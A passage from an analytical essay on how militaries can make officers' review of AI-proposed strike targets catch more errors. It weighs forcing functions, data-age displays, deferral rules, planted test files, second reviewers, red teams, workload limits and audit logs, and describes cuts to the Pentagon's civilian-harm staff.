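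The overall scores were almost identical, which suggests that forcing also led people to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the scores imply that when it was right, people got about 72 per cent correct if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67 per cent with forcing. In 100 questions, forcing prevented about five wrong answers and caused about four. This is a rough calculation, and the wrong answers attributed to forcing may be due to chance.

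The balance would be worse with more reliable software. If the same rates applied to 1,000 targets of which 20 were wrong, forcing would lead reviewers to catch about 4 wrong targets and reject 49 right ones. That is still much better than discarding files unread. But the rates come from people planning meals, and nobody knows whether they would hold for officers.

The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people always answered first, yet in most disagreements they switched to the answer of a robot whose answers were random. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy hard thinking gained the most from forcing. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its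 advice was wrong. A military that chooses its software by asking officers which screen they prefer may therefore choose the wrong one.

An officer who judges first watches the video and reads the intercepts before she sees a score, which takes minutes rather than seconds. This method also has a weakness that the meal experiment didn't have, because she knows the software put the warehouse in her queue and so already knows part of its answer. To hide that, staff would have to mix in buildings the software had passed over, and she would spend part of her day reviewing places nobody proposed to attack.

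### The date on the picture

At Minab, staff reviewed a school using a record that was years out of date. A simple precaution is to show, beside each piece of evidence, its source, when it was collected and when a person last checked it. Reading these details takes a few seconds. If the image supporting the label "depot" dates from 2018, the officer has a specific reason to ask for a new one, which she wouldn't have if it were from yesterday. The display should therefore lead officers to reject more files, mainly those most likely to be wrong. No experiment on targeting supports this, but Minab is a strong argument for it, and the changes to Maven since then are consistent with it.

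Dates can also be misleading, because a database may label an old entry with the date someone copied it. The safest course is to treat an entry with a missing or unclear date as old.

An article in The Cove drafts a procedure for Australian units in which the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and a flag for the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. The exchange would take perhaps fifteen seconds, and it would stop a commander from approving a target without knowing that software had proposed it. But the list doesn't include the age of the data, so a commander at Minab could have completed the exchange without hearing anything wrong.

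A spoken score also helps only if people agree on what it means. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Joint Staff had not standardised how confident intelligence staff must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified (Department of Defense OIG, 2026). The Joint Staff replied that its task had been to standardise the terms, not to set those levels. The inspector general's related advisory, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, is classified. In the Australian article's invented scenario, an ally's model gives a target a confidence of 0.94. The commander cannot know how often the model is right at that score, or whether her own side would consider it high enough.

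### A reason in her own words

A force can also require the officer to write down why she approves a target. This is worth doing only if she has to include something that she can't copy from the summary. An entry such as "Men unloaded long crates on Tuesday night, and no customers came on Wednesday" shows that she watched the video, whereas "Target confirmed" does not.

Doctors use a similar device when they have to rule out another diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which steps taken at the time of the decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. A reviewer looking at the warehouse would be asked what else the building could be and what they saw that rules that out. To answer honestly about the site at Minab, a reviewer would have had to look at a recent image.

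The Cove's article includes a script of five questions for the legal officer. One is whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI", which is close to what a good reason should establish. Another is what the commander would want to know if she had ten more seconds. The questions are good, but the legal officer in the scenario has only thirty seconds to advise, or six seconds per question, so he could answer properly only if he had already read the file.

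Writing reasons for 1,000 targets would take officers about 33 hours at two minutes per target. When the measure fails, it is usually because people paste in yesterday's reason or ask a language model to write one. An officer may also write in good faith that she saw something she didn't, just as the pilots "remembered" cues that had never been there. Supervisors can catch some of this by comparing officers' written reasons with a log of what they opened.

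### When should a machine pass a case to a person?

A force with too few reviewers has to choose which files get the long review. Deferral rules make that choice by formula. The computer scientist C. K. Chow set out the classic one in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If a model gives its best answer a probability *p*, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Let *d* be the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The model should decline to answer when

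1 − *p* > *d*.

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 2, then *d* is 0.02, and the model should decline every case where its confidence is below 0.98.

Chow's rule doesn't ask whether the reviewer will do any better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) with a method called learning to defer, in which the system also takes the person's likely errors into account. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of passing on a case as a charge if the expert is wrong plus a fixed charge for asking. Suppose the model is wrong with probability *m*, the officer with probability *h*, an error costs *L* and a review costs *c*. The system should defer when

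*mL* > *hL* + *c*.

With *L* at 100 and *c* at 2, the rule sorts three imaginary buildings as follows.

| Building | Model's chance of error | Officer's chance of error | Cost if the model answers | Cost if the officer reviews it | Who gets the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone shed in the desert | 1% | 3% | 1 | 5 | The model |
| Warehouse on the edge of a town | 10% | 4% | 10 | 6 | The officer |
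| Building under thick cloud | 30% | 35% | 30 | 37 | The model |

The two rules differ on the building under cloud. Chow's rule would send it to the officer because the model's confidence is low, while the newer rule would leave it with the model because the officer can't see through cloud either. Neither outcome is a good basis for a strike, and a sensible force would add a third option, waiting for another image.

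The system has to learn from past cases how likely it is to err and how likely the human expert is. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), use samples of the expert's decisions to train a classifier together with a "rejector", which picks the cases to pass on to the expert. They prove that a system that fully minimises their training objective will divide the cases in the best way. The proof assumes that future cases resemble the training cases. It also assumes that somebody knows the right answers to the training cases, but in war staff often never learn what was in a building.

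The rule also fails when the model gives a confident answer based on an outdated record. Suppose a database lists a school as a military site, and the model therefore estimates a 1 per cent chance of error. Its expected cost is 1 and the officer's is at least 2 because of the fixed charge, so the system never defers to her. If one in ten records of that age is wrong, the real expected cost of leaving the case with the model is 10. The model can account for this only if its inputs include the record's age and its training examples included old records that turned out to be wrong. A force can guard against such cases with fixed rules that ignore the score. For instance, it could send a person every file whose latest image is more than thirty days old, along with a new image so that she isn't relying on the same outdated record.

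The formula also keeps the expert's error rate constant, although people get tired. If a long night raises the officer's chance of error on the warehouse from 4 to 12 per cent, her expected loss rises from 6 to 14, which is more than the model's 10. A system updated with her new error rate would then stop sending her such cases, so the hardest targets would get less human review whenever staff were overworked. It would be better to let her rest and bring in somebody else.

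Deferring uncertain cases to human reviewers takes few resources and can focus their time where it helps. Whether it helps them reject wrong targets depends on whether the model has low confidence in those targets. It often does when the error comes from a blurred image, but usually doesn't when the error comes from a wrong record.

### Planting false targets

Airports check whether baggage screeners are paying attention by using software to insert pictures of guns and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. The software then tells screeners whether they caught each one. Screeners see threats more often as a result and get regular feedback, which officers reviewing targets seldom get.

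People miss far more of what they are searching for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. An officer checking targets proposed by good software is also looking for something rare, because few of the targets are wrong.

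A targeting staff could add files on known schools and bakeries to the queue, disguised as proposed targets, and count how many the reviewers reject. They would also have to add files on valid targets, such as known depots, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The staff could then judge reviewers by the share of wrong targets they reject and the share of valid ones they reject by mistake.

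Planted files are better for judging a team or a screen design than for grading individuals, because results for one officer build up slowly. An officer who reviews 16 files a day, one in 50 of them planted, would need about twelve weeks to see 20. Even then, if she caught 15 of the 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. A team of ten would see 20 between them in about a week. Planting files at this rate adds 2 per cent to the work.

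Planted threats don't guarantee good screening. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although those airports had used projected threats for years. The testers tested the whole checkpoint, not only the X-ray screening, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a good score in an artificial test. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted files by small signs, such as a missing serial number. If they come to expect many wrong files, they may reject more files, right or wrong.

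A false target planted to test reviewers could also lead to a real strike, a danger that planted guns in airport X-ray images don't carry. In 2003, a false missile track on a Patriot system led to the death of a Navy pilot. Software would have to remove every planted file before anyone assigned a weapon, and commanders should use the method only for planned strikes, where there is time to check that the files are gone. No well-known trial has tested planted files with a working targeting staff.

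### Second opinions

Another draft procedure in The Cove requires a second authority to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk, for example when an ally supplied the recommendation or civilians are likely to be near. How much this helps depends on what the second reviewer looks at. Suppose each of two reviewers rejects 60 per cent of wrong targets and 5 per cent of right ones, either can stop a strike, and their mistakes are independent.

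| | Wrong targets stopped, of 20 | Right targets stopped, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 | 49 |
| Two independent reviewers | About 17 | About 96 |

The second reviewer stops about 5 more wrong strikes, but also 47 more right ones. For depots that will still be there tomorrow, this may be well worth the delay. But the figures assume that the two reviewers judge independently, and real pairs often don't. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulator, for example, two-person crews did no better than people working alone. A second officer who reads the same summary and can see that a colleague has already signed it adds little, so she should get the raw material and not the first officer's verdict.

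A red team has the more specific job of arguing against the plan. American doctrine describes it as an independent group that explores alternatives and considers operations from other people's perspectives. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm assigned red teams to prevent mistaken identification. A red team could ask about the warehouse, "If this were a bakery, what would we expect to see?" and then look for those signs. The Army reopened a school to train red teams, and its first course ran for nearly six weeks in 2023, but the Army has since stopped paying for the instructors. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that it was exploring other training with the University at Albany.

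Software might do some of the work of review. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. It proposes using AI as a "live red team" to challenge every recommendation, and other software to find relevant precedents and warn of objections that allies might have.

Suppose such a program flagged 18 of the 20 wrong targets and a tenth of the 980 right ones. People could spend half an hour on each of the 116 flagged targets in 58 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. One flagged target in six or seven would be wrong, which is often enough to keep a reviewer interested. This would be much better than rushing through the whole list. But the program would miss two wrong targets, and officers might treat the lack of a flag as clearance, as some staff reportedly did with Maven.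 If the program used the same database as the software that proposed the targets, it would probably miss far more than two.

The War on the Rocks article acknowledges several of these problems. Questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and software may influence a decision by determining which options a commander sees. The article treats solving these problems as a requirement for designers. That is a reasonable aim, but the article cites no trial in which anyone has done so.

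### Time, workload and practice

A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but reviewers can also easily evade it. In the meal experiment, the 30-second wait came before the suggestion appeared, when people had nothing to do except think about the picture. A timer that starts after the officer has seen the system's suggestion, such as "depot, 0.94", may have much less effect. A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 targets would take about eight hours.

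Limiting the number of targets per reviewer removes the reason to hurry. If an officer spends half an hour on each file, the software would show her at most 16 in an eight-hour shift. Nobody knows at what number her judgement begins to suffer, so a force would have to test this with planted files.

The limit creates a backlog. If the software proposes 20 targets a day for each officer, her backlog grows by four a day and reaches 120 after a month. By then the oldest files rest on month-old evidence, so the limit has worsened the problem of outdated information. A force could let files expire and require staff to gather fresh evidence before resubmitting them. A commander under attack will also want to lift the limit, sometimes with good reason. He is less likely to lift it out of habit if he has to get a superior's consent and record it.

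In the flight simulator, training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and included it in mission rehearsals, according to the Department of Defense OIG. Going by the flight research, such training should help an officer recognise that a bakery has been wrongly labelled "depot", but not notice a clinic that nobody has labelled.

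People who rely on a machine can lose skill quickly, and regular practice without it is the obvious remedy to try. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths that may turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers compared different patients at different times, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. They also did not test whether regular unaided practice would have prevented it.

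If a reviewer worked one shift in ten without the software, she would spend a tenth less time on the queue. Staff could still use her findings from those shifts by comparing them with the software's and looking into the differences. In a busy war, though, commanders will be tempted to cancel these shifts first, because nobody notices the loss of skill until the software fails.

### Refusals and records

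Some reasons for refusing a target have nothing to do with errors. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a force *could* lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether it *should*. The article gives the hypothetical example of a commander who is responsible for many deaths and can lawfully be attacked, but who is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire. A strike would probably end those talks. Software checking the legal criteria would find no reason to object, so the reviewing officer needs the authority to refuse for reasons outside those criteria.

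An officer with the authority to refuse targets can easily be discouraged from using it. If a headquarters praises its staff for targets approved per hour, an officer who refuses many will look slow. A force could make refusal the default whenever she is unconvinced, and require anyone who overrules her to sign for the decision. But authority alone doesn't help her tell wrong targets from right ones.

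Records don't help with the target under review, but they make it possible to check whether other practices work. The last of the Australian draft procedures requires a record after each AI-recommended strike, naming the model, its confidence, the evidence staff used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Higher headquarters would combine the records and use them to revise doctrine. Another procedure has staff flag a recommendation when they don't know where the training data came from, when an ally supplied it, or when someone has recently updated the model. The flag doesn't stop the strike but makes a later review more likely. In a coalition that shares most of its targets, staff might have to flag nearly every recommendation, and people would stop noticing the flags.

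Records let investigators work out how a mistake happened. War on the Rocks gives the example of the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, after which investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. They couldn't do that for a target that software had proposed in a way nobody can trace. A useful log would keep the version of the model, the data it received, its output, each item the officer opened and for how long, and the reason for her decision. It should cover refusals as well as strikes. Storage is cheap, and most of the work is in reading the records. If auditors spent two hours on each of ten files chosen at random from every 1,000, they would need 20 hours per 1,000 files.

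Logs don't help if nobody reads them, or if investigators open them only after a strike has made the news. An officer who knows that a log records how many minutes she spends on a review may also learn to click through every item. The Cove's article points out that lawyers may need to review a decision-support system again after its supplier changes the model. An audit done before the change may be a poor guide to how the updated system behaves.

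### What happened to the Pentagon's specialists

Most of these measures need people whose job is to run them. The Pentagon began building such a staff in August 2022, when it adopted a plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives for preventing and responding to civilian harm. The inspector general found real progress by February 2025. The Pentagon had hired specialists, written policies, and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise its commands.

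That month, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the center or cutting it heavily. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the programme shrank anyway. Commands lost or reassigned their specialists, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped funding a shared database for recording civilian harm and the lessons from it. None of the 11 objectives was complete by the September 2025 deadline, and the inspector general now considered all of them at risk, including the one on misidentification and cognitive bias. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (2026) reports that it had about 40 staff in January 2025 and then lost roughly two-thirds. Before the cuts, it had trained 212 people from the commands, the intelligence agencies and the State Department, according to The Intercept (2026).

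The Pentagon disputes part of this account. Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, replied that the center still had full-time staff, as the law requires, and that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Joint Staff said it was already sharing lessons and training materials. Neither reply satisfied the inspector general, who left both recommendations open.

The plan had other problems besides the cuts. Many offices had struggled to hire qualified people, the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, and users who tested the database had found it unusable. The inspector general examined whether offices had completed the plan's actions, not whether those actions had prevented mistaken strikes. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended that the Pentagon set measures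 of how well the plan worked, but the Pentagon disagreed. As a result, nobody can say how many strikes on wrong targets the specialists prevented. This made it easier to cut the specialists, and it makes the damage from cutting them hard to estimate.

### Comparing the measures

The judgements in this table are partly guesses, because direct evidence from targeting is so thin.

| Measure | Would a reviewer reject more wrong targets? | Would she reject many right ones? | Best evidence |
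|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the answer | Yes, somewhat | Possibly | An experiment with pictures of meals |
| Source and age of data | Yes, where records are old | Few | The failure at Minab |
| A reason that rules out alternatives | Probably | Few | Research on medical diagnosis |
| Deferral by score | Only if the model is unsure of them | Few | Mathematics, under assumptions that war breaks |
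| Planted files | Probably, through feedback | Some, if she grows suspicious | Airport screening |
| A second reviewer | Only with separate evidence | Yes | Flight simulators, where pairs did no better |
| A red team | Probably, with separate evidence | Depends on how often it objects | None from a trial |
| A limit on targets per reviewer | Probably | Few, but some files expire unread | None that isolates workload |
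| Practice without the machine | Over months or years | Few | Loss of skill among doctors |
| Authority to refuse | Only if she has grounds | Few | None from a trial |
| Logs and audits | Later, if someone acts on them | Few | Investigations of past strikes |

Measures that give the reviewer new facts seem better than those that add a step or a signature. Showing the age of the evidence probably brings the most benefit for the effort, since it takes seconds and addresses an error that killed more than 150 people. It works best with a limit on workload, so that an officer who sees an old date has time to ask for a new picture.

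A force could replace many of these guesses with evidence in a few weeks. It could give old target files to two groups of 30 officers, one using the present screen and one using a new design. If each officer reviewed 3 wrong files hidden among 30 sound ones, at ten minutes a file, the work would take less than a day. With about 90 reviews of wrong files and 900 of sound ones in each group, the trial would probably detect a rise in correct rejections from 50 to 70 per cent, or in mistaken rejections from 5 to 8.5 per cent. It might need somewhat more officers, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The Pentagon already has suitable files, including those on the school at Minab and the car in Kabul.
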